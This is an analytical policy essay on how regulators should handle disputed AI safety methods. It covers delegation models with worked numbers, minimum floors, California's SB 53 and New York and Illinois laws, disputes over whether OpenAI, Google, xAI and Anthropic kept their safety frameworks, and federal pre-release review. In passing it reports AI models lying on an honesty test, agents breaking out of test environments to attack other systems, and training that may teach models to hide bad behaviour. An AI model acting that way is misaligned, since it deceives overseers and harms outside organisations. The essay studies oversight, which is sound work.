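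Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, object that companies' current approaches often lack the systematic rigour of other high-risk industries. Karnofsky concedes this but thinks critics should ask instead how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have listed as open. That tests effort fairly well but safety less well, because a company can revise a framework to make it laxer. He also wrote that nobody could yet study the dangerous systems because they didn't exist, but OpenAI now treats GPT-6 Astra as able to help novices create known biological threats. Developers and regulators have more to study than in 2024, so it is harder to excuse a lack of rigour by saying it is too early.

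### When rules or prior approval work better

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) compares broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a duty to test models under a named protocol. Rules are more predictable and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date, and companies can satisfy them without achieving their purpose. Principles last longer and leave the company to find a good method, which it probably knows more about than the regulator. But they make it less clear who is responsible if the method turns out to be bad.

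"From Principles to Rules" argues that how specific a requirement should be depends on how well the risk is understood, whether a particular behaviour is known to reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the company's incentives match the public's. For frontier AI, poor understanding of the risks favours principles, while the mismatch in incentives favours rules or close supervision. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles under close supervision, building up the regulator's expertise quickly, and probably moving towards rules over time. For instance, it would keep a duty to have a safety framework fairly abstract, because experts disagree widely about which protections suit which capabilities.

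They list seven assumptions behind this advice and say that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules. One particularly important assumption is that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since it's often easier to find a flaw in a test than to design a better one. But if a regulator can't judge those practices, a principle such as "test adequately" leaves the developer's choice unreviewed.

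American nuclear regulators initially had more relevant expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology, so they wrote specific requirements. They moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island.

A regulator can also require approval before release. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the U.S. Food and Drug Administration as its model and defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. Because the FDA can refuse a drug, companies test more and follow the agency's preferred practices more closely. They also care about their reputation with the agency, since most of their future profits depend on drugs it hasn't approved yet. Frontier developers release one model after another, so a veto might influence them similarly.

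To run an approval system, a regulator must be able to identify the product and the companies that make it, measure the risk, observe development and testing, and enforce a ban on unapproved activity. Drug regulators usually can. For example, researchers know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI fits these conditions poorly because the product is hard to define, some harms are too uncertain to assign reliable probabilities, risks can spread, and many parties contribute to a finished system.

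Some obstacles to requiring government approval before an AI model's release are easier to remove than others. Officials could identify frontier companies fairly easily because they are few and large. Officials can observe drug trials partly because companies must register experimental drugs, and a law could require something similar for AI. Measuring the risk is harder, because requiring a test by law doesn't make the test valid. A veto over release would also miss models that a company uses only internally. So approval might already work for a few well-understood hazards, but for the rest, officials would often have to approve or refuse a model based on a test that experts don't trust.

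### Weighing the developer's knowledge against its bias

A simple model in the tradition of the economist Bengt Holmström, who studied when to let a better-informed but self-interested party decide, makes the trade-off more precise. Suppose there is a best level of precaution for a model, which nobody knows exactly. The regulator's estimate is right on average but has an error variance of $R$. The developer's estimate has an error variance of $D$, and the developer then chooses a level that is too lax by $b$, because precaution costs it money. If the harm from a wrong choice grows with the square of the error, a prescribed level has an expected loss of $R$. Leaving the choice to the developer has an expected loss of

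$$E[(\varepsilon-b)^2]=D+b^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the developer's random error. The regulator should delegate if $b^2+D<R$.

Suppose $R=9$, $D=1$ and $b=2$. Delegating leads to a loss of $b^2+D=5$, which is less than the loss of 9 from prescribing a method, so the regulator should delegate even though it knows the developer is biased. If the developer understands the problem much less well, so that $D=6.25$, the loss from delegating rises to 10.25 and the regulator should prescribe. But if the regulator can review the developer's choice, and the review cuts the bias to $b=1$, the loss falls to 7.25 and delegating is better again.

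The condition can also be written as $b^2<R-D$, so expert disagreement favours delegation only if it adds more to the regulator's uncertainty than to the developer's. If a dispute adds 5 to both variances, $R-D$ doesn't change and neither does the right decision. Disputes over how to score refusals often do affect the regulator more, because the developer can test a helpful-only version of the model. But the developer may know little more than the regulator about whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to rare, high-stakes situations, in which case even a small bias makes delegation worse.

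The regulator can't just ask the developer for its estimate and prescribe a method on that basis, because the developer has a reason to slant the estimate. Coglianese and Lazer argue that companies have no motive to reveal what they know about the effects of their behaviour. Review is more useful if the developer has to show results that officials can check.

Review can also do harm, because a developer that expects hard questions may choose the method that is easiest to defend instead of the one it thinks is best. If review cuts $b$ to 1 but raises $D$ from 6.25 to 8.25, the loss from delegation is 9.25 and the regulator should prescribe. Regulators can be biased too. Schuett and colleagues mention a regulator that cares mainly about avoiding accidents and ignores the harm to innovation. With a regulatory bias of $a$, the loss from prescription is $R+a^2$.

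Nobody has measured these quantities for frontier AI, so the model can show what evidence matters but can't give an answer by itself. A regulator could collect some of this evidence by asking its own scientists and the developer to forecast how an AI model will behave after release, then comparing their errors. It could also check whether the developer consistently chooses the cheaper or faster of the disputed methods. Ten such choices in a row would suggest a large $b$, though a single one proves little.

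### Minimum floors and catastrophic mistakes

The regulator can set minimum requirements and let the developer decide anything beyond them. This is a compromise between prescribing a single method and leaving the choice entirely to the developer.

Suppose the right amount of testing for a model is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 weeks. The developer knows which it is and the regulator doesn't, but the developer always tests for two weeks less than it should. The table gives the average squared error under four arrangements. In the last column, errors from too little testing count ten times as much, while errors from too much testing count the same as before.

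| Arrangement | Both errors equally bad | Too little testing ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses freely | 4 | 40 |
| Developer chooses, with a three-week minimum | 2.8 | 26.2 |
| Every model gets six weeks | 8 | 44 |
| Every model gets nine weeks | 17 | 18.8 |

If the two errors are equally bad, the floor works best. It stops the developer from doing almost nothing but lets it use its own knowledge to decide what to do for models that need more than the minimum. The regulator also needs to know much less to set a floor than to prescribe a method, because people who disagree about the best method may still agree that some methods are inadequate.

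American meat regulation combines each plant's own plan with limits that the Department of Agriculture sets for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Coglianese and Lazer explain that these limits wouldn't be enough by themselves, because inspectors test only some of the meat and plants sometimes have to ship it before the laboratory results arrive. Coglianese and Crum suggest that the law could set a comparable minimum for chatbots by requiring them to give details of a crisis line when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. For frontier models, an obvious minimum is a ban on releasing any model that hasn't been tested for dangerous capabilities at all, even if experts disagree about which test is best.

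A regulatory floor can become too detailed. Each added requirement makes violations easier for an inspector to spot but leaves the company less room to adapt, and with enough requirements the floor becomes a prescriptive rule.

The right-hand column shows what happens when laxity can be catastrophic. A nine-week rule wastes a lot of time on models that need two, but here it is much better than leaving the choice to the developer, even if the developer must meet the three-week floor. Deference that makes sense for ordinary errors can therefore be reckless for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. The risk of catastrophe also undermines Karnofsky's strategy of releasing early and improving, which works only if people survive the early mistakes and can learn from them.

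But high stakes don't always favour prescription. If review cut the developer's shortfall from two weeks to one, the loss in the right-hand column would be 10, which is lower than the loss under the nine-week rule. Careful review is worth much more when the harm could be catastrophic, so a regulator that can do it well may still be right to delegate.

Longer testing is also usually safer, so a cautious regulator can require extra weeks of it. Many disputed methods don't work this way. More training against bad behaviour, for example, may only teach the model to hide it. Where neither more nor less of a method is reliably safer, the regulator may have to restrict the model's release or use until there is better evidence.

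### A floor in the wrong place

The effect of a minimum safety requirement depends on which company must meet it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue. They find that a weak safety requirement can make the final product less safe if it applies only to the specialist.

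A simple case with a fixed, equal split of revenue shows how. Let $g$ be the safety that the developer adds and $s$ the safety of the finished product. Buyers pay more for a safer product, so each company receives $s$ in revenue, and each pays the square of the safety it adds:

$$U_{\text{developer}}=s-g^2,\qquad U_{\text{specialist}}=s-(s-g)^2.$$

Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 of safety, because adding more would cost it more than the extra safety would bring in. The product then has a safety level of 1, and each company makes 0.75.

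Now the law requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.9. The product was already above that level, but the requirement lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 because the developer can now add nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.9 alone. The specialist still makes a profit of $0.9-0.81=0.09$, so it stays in business, and the developer's profit rises to 0.9.

If the law instead requires the developer to add at least 0.6 and the finished product to reach 1.2, each company adds 0.6. Safety rises to 1.2 and each company makes 0.84, more than it made without regulation. Each had been spending too little because the other took half of the benefit. The two minimums commit both to spending more.

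Laufer and colleagues find the backfiring effect across a wide range of settings. In their numerical example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields. Their model assumes that the regulator can measure safety and strictly enforce its floors, both of which are difficult when methods are disputed. The result is still a warning against deferring to frontier developers while putting all the firm duties on the companies that build on their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a practical reason for the same caution. A developer may train a model in a way that gives it a tendency to deceive, and the model's users will generally have little ability to detect it.

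### Whether varied methods are safer

A single mandated method could fail everywhere at once, whereas developers that choose for themselves will probably make different mistakes. Suppose there are five developers and each method has a 10% chance of failing. If all five use the same method, and a flaw in it affects them all, the chance that they all fail is 10%. If they use five methods that fail independently, that chance falls to $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, but the chance that at least one fails rises to $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%.

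| | One mandated method | Five independent methods |
|---|---|---|
| All five developers fail | 10% | 0.001% |
| At least one fails | 10% | 41% |
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The top row matters if people can switch to a safe model when another fails. Variety is then a large advantage. For example, hospitals that depend on AI might cope with a fault in one company's model if four others still worked.

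The middle row matters if a single failure is enough to cause the harm. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try all five models and needs only one whose safeguards don't work. Using five different methods instead of one makes it about four times as likely that at least one model will fail. To bring that chance back down to 10%, each method would need a failure rate of about 2.1%.

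For harms that add up, such as losses from ordinary fraud, the average number of failures matters most. Variety in developers' methods makes very good and very bad years rarer but doesn't change that average.

The advantage in the top row also depends heavily on the developers' methods failing independently. That is doubtful for frontier developers, who read the same research and use many of the same techniques. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw defeats all five methods, and separate flaws bring each developer's total failure rate to 10%. The chance that all five fail is then about 5%, some 5,000 times higher than if failures were independent. The chance that at least one fails is still about 27%.

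Variety also lets people compare methods, a benefit these figures leave out. If five developers try five approaches and publish the results, the regulator may find that one approach fails only 2% of the time and then require it, or at least expect it, from everyone. This is a good reason to leave the choice to developers early on, when mistakes are recoverable, and to become more prescriptive later. The comparison depends on developers reporting their failures as well as their successes.

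When one developer's failure is enough to cause harm, variety within each company would be better. If every developer used two independent methods, either of which could prevent the harm, each developer would fail 1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five failed would be about 4.9%. A regulator could require two such methods without specifying which, but it would have to check that they were independent, unlike OpenAI's two protections for Astra.

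## American state laws that let developers write their own safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois let frontier developers choose their own safety methods. Each state's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but gives no official the job of deciding whether the framework is good enough. These laws are more deferential than the federal meat rules, under which a plant breaks the law if its food safety plan is inadequate.

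### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have imposed outside safety audits, a "kill switch" and clearer liability for harm on the largest developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A year later he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

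California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, the central provision, requires a large developer to write, follow and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. Four relate directly to disputes about methods: how the developer sets and tests the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews those safeguards before a release, and how it uses third parties to check its work. The other six are technical standards, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased models, safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the developer's own use of its models.

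A framework can ignore any harm too small to count as a "catastrophic risk." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the term covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

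The law doesn't require a particular method for any of the ten topics. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. So the company that tests its model's refusals with 300 recorded prompts could write in its framework that it runs this test, that it releases a model if none of the prompts works, and that it doesn't use human attackers. On the committee's reading, this framework would be lawful even if most outside experts thought the test far too weak.

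Once the company publishes its framework, it must follow it. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. The company would have a good reason to redact the 300 prompts, since publishing a list of attacks would help attackers. But without the prompts, an outside scientist trying to judge the test would lack its most important part.

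The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and section 22757.12 sets no standard for the justification. Because the 30 days run from the change, a company could apparently adopt a weaker test, release a model under it and publish its justification a few weeks later.

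Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage it, or how well they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable under the circumstances. A company that claimed to have run 300 prompts after running 100 would have trouble using this exemption. It would be easier to use for a claim that the 300 prompts show a model to be safe, because the company could point to experts who agree, and a court would probably hesitate to call one side of a live scientific dispute unreasonable. The ban therefore works much better against false reports of what a company did than against overconfidence in a disputed method. The exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that departs from its framework in good faith still violates that duty.

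A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, a developer can incur the penalty by failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report a safety incident, or failing to follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private parties can't sue over a violation, except for employees who suffer retaliation for reporting problems.

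Earlier, stronger versions of the bill required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million, and made no exception for good faith. Legislators gave up all three to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's analysis.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred releases that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A developer could have followed its own safety plan and still broken the law by releasing a dangerous model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and, according to *The new frontier*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California".

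The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to write and follow a framework on the same ten topics as in California, but New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each. The amended act does not ban dangerous releases. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost them $3 million.

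New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act, write rules to implement it, and add reporting and publication requirements if it chooses. The office could perhaps use these powers to make a developer explain why it chose 300 prompts over a human team, but it would be much harder to read them as letting the office reject that choice.

Illinois went further on checking. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. But the audit covers only the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls for compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden.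 The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the final one, requires the auditor to report whether the developer "has substantially complied". An auditor would therefore check that the company ran its 300 prompts and reported the results honestly, but wouldn't find it non-compliant for failing to use human attackers, even if the auditor thought it should have.

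| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Developer must follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mandatory independent audit | No | No | Yearly, on compliance |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State standard for adequate safeguards | None | None | None |

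The Illinois penalties in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states' laws require a framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer judges the adequacy of its own safeguards, and the state checks at most that the developer followed the procedure it described.

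### Disputes over whether developers kept their word

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, thought it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Despite many alleged violations, there appears to have been no public penalty under the law as of December, although California has sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

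Most of the public accusations come from The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the group's findings, including one about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026, and it was the first the company rated "High" in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project interprets OpenAI's safety framework as requiring models with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model pursued goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI said in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

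According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, and it didn't think this model was. It also acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and found no ambiguity.

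If the framework in question counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the attorney general could have treated the release as a violation. A court would then have had to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant, but not whether a model this good at hacking needs protections against misalignment, or whether a developer should release such a model without a reliable test of its autonomy. The public has a stake in those last two questions, but a duty to follow one's own framework reduces them to a question about the framework's wording. Section 22757.12 doesn't tell courts how to read an ambiguous framework. A rule that resolved doubts against the company that wrote it would be a simple improvement.

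Gallagher's other cases vary in strength. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied, and later added that the company had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on a new model. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, and Google may well have done the extra tests without publishing them.

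The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depends on a close reading of OpenAI's text. A case involving xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, predates SB 53 but is easier to check because the company had set a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

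### Weakening the promise

A developer can also change its promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if a model reached certain capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy without that commitment. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change, writing that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

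Karnofsky's point deserves some weight, since people may test a model less honestly if they can satisfy a rule by convincing themselves that the model isn't dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe regulators as facing the same trap. But a company can respond to this pressure without dropping the rule. For example, it could let an outsider decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

SB 53 seems to have had little effect on the change. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. She describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If only the thinner document counts as the company's framework under SB 53, the law doesn't require Anthropic to keep the policy's more detailed promises or to justify dropping them.

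A court might not accept this division. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a detailed scaling policy seems to fit that definition whatever its author calls it. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. An attorney general could test both arguments, but until that happens, a developer has reason to keep its legally binding promises separate from the ones it makes to the public.

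### How a duty to keep promises can reward vague ones

Suppose one company's framework promises that a human team will attack each new model for two weeks before release, and a rival's promises "appropriate testing". Because a competitor is about to launch, skipping the two-week test would be worth $5 million to either company. If both skip it, the state has a 90% chance of proving a violation by the first company but only a 5% chance of proving one by the second, which can argue that a shorter test was appropriate.

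| | Precise promise | Vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the state proves a violation | 90% | 5% |
| Expected fine if the maximum is $1 million | $0.9 million | $0.05 million |
| Expected fine if the maximum is $10 million | $9 million | $0.5 million |

With California's maximum fine of $1 million, both companies are better off financially if they skip the test. Gallagher argues that such a fine does little to deter a company like Anthropic, whose revenue was then reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

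Higher fines can't solve the problem without some rule about what a framework must contain, because they make precise promises more binding but also less attractive to make. Restoring the $10 million maximum from the earlier bill would deter the company with the precise promise from skipping the test, since it would expect to lose $9 million to gain $5 million. The company with the vague promise would still skip the test, and the first company would probably switch to a vague word like "appropriate" in its own framework the next year.

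Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is so easy to comply with. The Illinois audits will catch companies that ignore their frameworks or misreport what they did, which is worth doing. But the audits will also make violations easier to prove, most of all against companies whose promises are specific enough to check.

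Some pressures do favor detailed frameworks. Anthropic wrote its detailed policy before any law required one, so a company can evidently have other reasons to commit itself, such as its reputation with customers and staff. Frameworks are also public, so critics can mock a vague one. New York's requirement to describe methods "in detail" should help more, especially if the state's new office writes a rule about how much detail is enough. But a developer could still describe a weak test in detail, as the company with the 300 prompts would.

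### Carnegie's defence and ARI's criticism

The fullest recent defence of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). They argue that the law offers a way out of the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims and write better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a similar view and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

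The Carnegie report's contributors know the law well but have a stake in it. Scott Singer, its lead writer, also helped write the 2025 California report that proposed "trust but verify". Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' safety reports, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has joined OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves.

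The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives some support to the argument that disclosure produces evidence. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its safety report only because both were public, and it found the company's own admission on page 29. But OpenAI had already released the model, and no independent body existed to decide who was right.

The "verify" half of the law is also the weaker one. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Incident reports also provide little evidence. CalMatters notes that SB 53 sets a high bar for mandatory reports, which mostly cover incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already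 happened. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it may not cover much of what went wrong in 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Because the law's main purpose is to collect evidence, it should have collected evidence about those attacks. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs better incident reporting and stronger means of evaluation, and they don't want regulation to stop at SB 53.

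ARI's more fundamental objection, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, is that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is true of the three state laws. Better verification wouldn't change it, because a state could confirm that every developer follows its own framework even if every framework is too weak.

The Carnegie report's argument is a good reason for passing SB 53 before writing detailed technical rules. It is a weaker reason for the state to keep setting no minimum standard, since the state can set a basic one without knowing which test is best. The disputed cases also suggest that waiting is risky, because developers can lower their standards faster than the state learns what standards to set.

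### ARI's blueprint for adequacy standards

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal law to fill this gap. It would apply to companies that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would still write its own framework, which would have to cover weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, the company would have to explain how it tests for it, why those tests are sufficient, and what results would make it act.

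A federal regulator would then set minimum standards for all the frameworks and update them periodically, drawing on the companies' own commitments, government analysis and independent research. The regulator would have to use its own judgement rather than simply average what companies already do. If one company showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of every company at the next update. This is close to letting developers try different methods and then raising the minimum standard to match the best.

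The blueprint separates whether a company follows its framework from whether the framework meets the federal minimum. At first, the government would assess both by testing models and keeping a standing team of examiners for each company, much as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Private verifiers might eventually take over some of the compliance checks, but not the judgement about adequacy, which ARI thinks only the government should make because it shapes future policy. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

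Two parts of the blueprint become difficult to apply when experts disagree about methods. The first is ARI's proposal that each new set of standards leave the public with at least as large a margin of safety as the last one, even if scientific advances allow some technical requirements to be relaxed. This would stop the kind of retreat that Anthropic made in February. But nobody can measure the margin reliably. If the regulator replaced a fixed list of prompts with a human team, some experts would call that an improvement and others a loss of rigour. A company that liked the old test could then argue that the change was unlawful.

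ARI also proposes that when a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute, the developer should halt development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. This reverses the present default, which lets the developer proceed. A halt makes sense if a mistake could be catastrophic and the dispute can be resolved within weeks, but some of the disputes described above show no sign of ending. If any qualified critic could trigger a halt by doubting that OpenAI's better alignment makes up for its loss of monitorability, GPT-6 Astra might never have been released. ARI does not specify who would have to raise the dispute or how strong their case would have to be. A workable version would need an official who decides whether an objection is serious, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if the science is still unsettled when the deadline passes.

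California's government is moving toward ARI's position. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, and they reported in November. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main proposals. The state would set baseline standards that every developer must meet, and independent bodies would check compliance during training as well as at release. Two new California laws provide for bodies of this kind. The recommendations need approval from the legislature, which returns on 7 December. Wiblin, who supports the plan, reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on it.

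### What developers have proposed

Developers want federal legislation too, though of a lighter kind. In 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Model Transparency Framework as a template for state, federal or international law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared it with six state bills, the European Union's code of practice and the voluntary commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. All nine included a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. CSIS ranked Anthropic's proposal and the Seoul commitments as the lightest, and found that only Anthropic's proposal had no requirements for physical or digital security. CSIS called this surprising, given how valuable a model's weights are to its developer.

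By 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. ARI judges that none of the available proposals would require adequate safety practices. ARI has a rival plan, but its judgement fits the pattern in the states, where developers' own practices became the model for legislation. CSIS found that bills close to existing industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, and the RAISE Act both lost their mandatory outside evaluations during the legislative process.

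A company can legitimately argue for a law it finds acceptable, and Anthropic's support may well have helped SB 53 pass. But a legislature that turns current practice into law should know that it is letting developers decide how much the law will demand of their choice of method, as well as letting them make that choice.

### Federal review before release

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but in 2026 federal officials began to intervene before models were released. CSIS traces the change to April, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would allow such models to be released to the public only after they had "been proven safe".

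The executive order that followed in June was much milder and set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, also added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Then, on 12 June, the government used export controls to block non-U.S. citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

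ARI adds that the administration asked OpenAI that month to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. It considers the request and the restrictions on Anthropic a de facto licensing system, and its later blueprint describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI and CSIS describe only a voluntary testing programme, one export directive and one request, which is less than that phrase suggests. Still, a company that has just watched its competitor lose foreign customers overnight won't treat a request from the same government as optional.

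The main objection to this kind of review is that developers can't prepare for it. If officials published the tests they rely on and the results that worry them, a developer could run the tests early, fix any problems and plan its release. The FDA's veto can push drug companies towards the agency's preferred tests because the companies know what those tests are. When developers don't know the grounds for a veto, they have more reason to build relationships with officials than to improve their tests.

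Secret criteria are also easy to abuse. An administration could delay a company that has criticised it and let through one that hasn't, and outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a technical judgement. ARI therefore wants the consequences of a violation protected from "political whims". Even honest officials may treat similar cases differently if they never have to record why they stopped one model and cleared another.

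Outsiders also cannot tell how much the government is deferring. Officials who clear a model may have run their own tests, checked the developer's, or only read its summary, and each would justify a different amount of public confidence. A private conversation between a company and the White House leaves no public record, unlike disclosure under SB 53.

Officials have reasons to want some discretion. CSIS observes that the government stepped in when a model reached a capability that the voluntary frameworks didn't cover, and a published list of criteria might not have covered it either. If officials published the exact results that trigger a delay, developers could learn how to stay just below them, and attackers could learn what a model can do. These are arguments for keeping some details confidential and for having an emergency power. They aren't arguments against publishing the general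 criteria, or against giving the developer the reasons in private and letting a court review them.

Both ARI and the California agencies have proposed emergency powers with limits of this kind. Under ARI's blueprint, a federal order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In California, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that works, lift the order once the danger passed, and investigate what went wrong. A developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime.

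Emergency powers of this sort wouldn't settle the more common case, in which no disaster is imminent and experts disagree about whether a developer has tested its model properly. For that, the regulator needs a published standard for judging the developer's method and a procedure for applying it before release.

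## The European Union's state-of-the-art test

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with methods that meet the "state of the art". No official has to apply this standard before a model is released, and its effect depends largely on who decides what "state of the art" means.

### How the AI Act and the Code of Practice fit together

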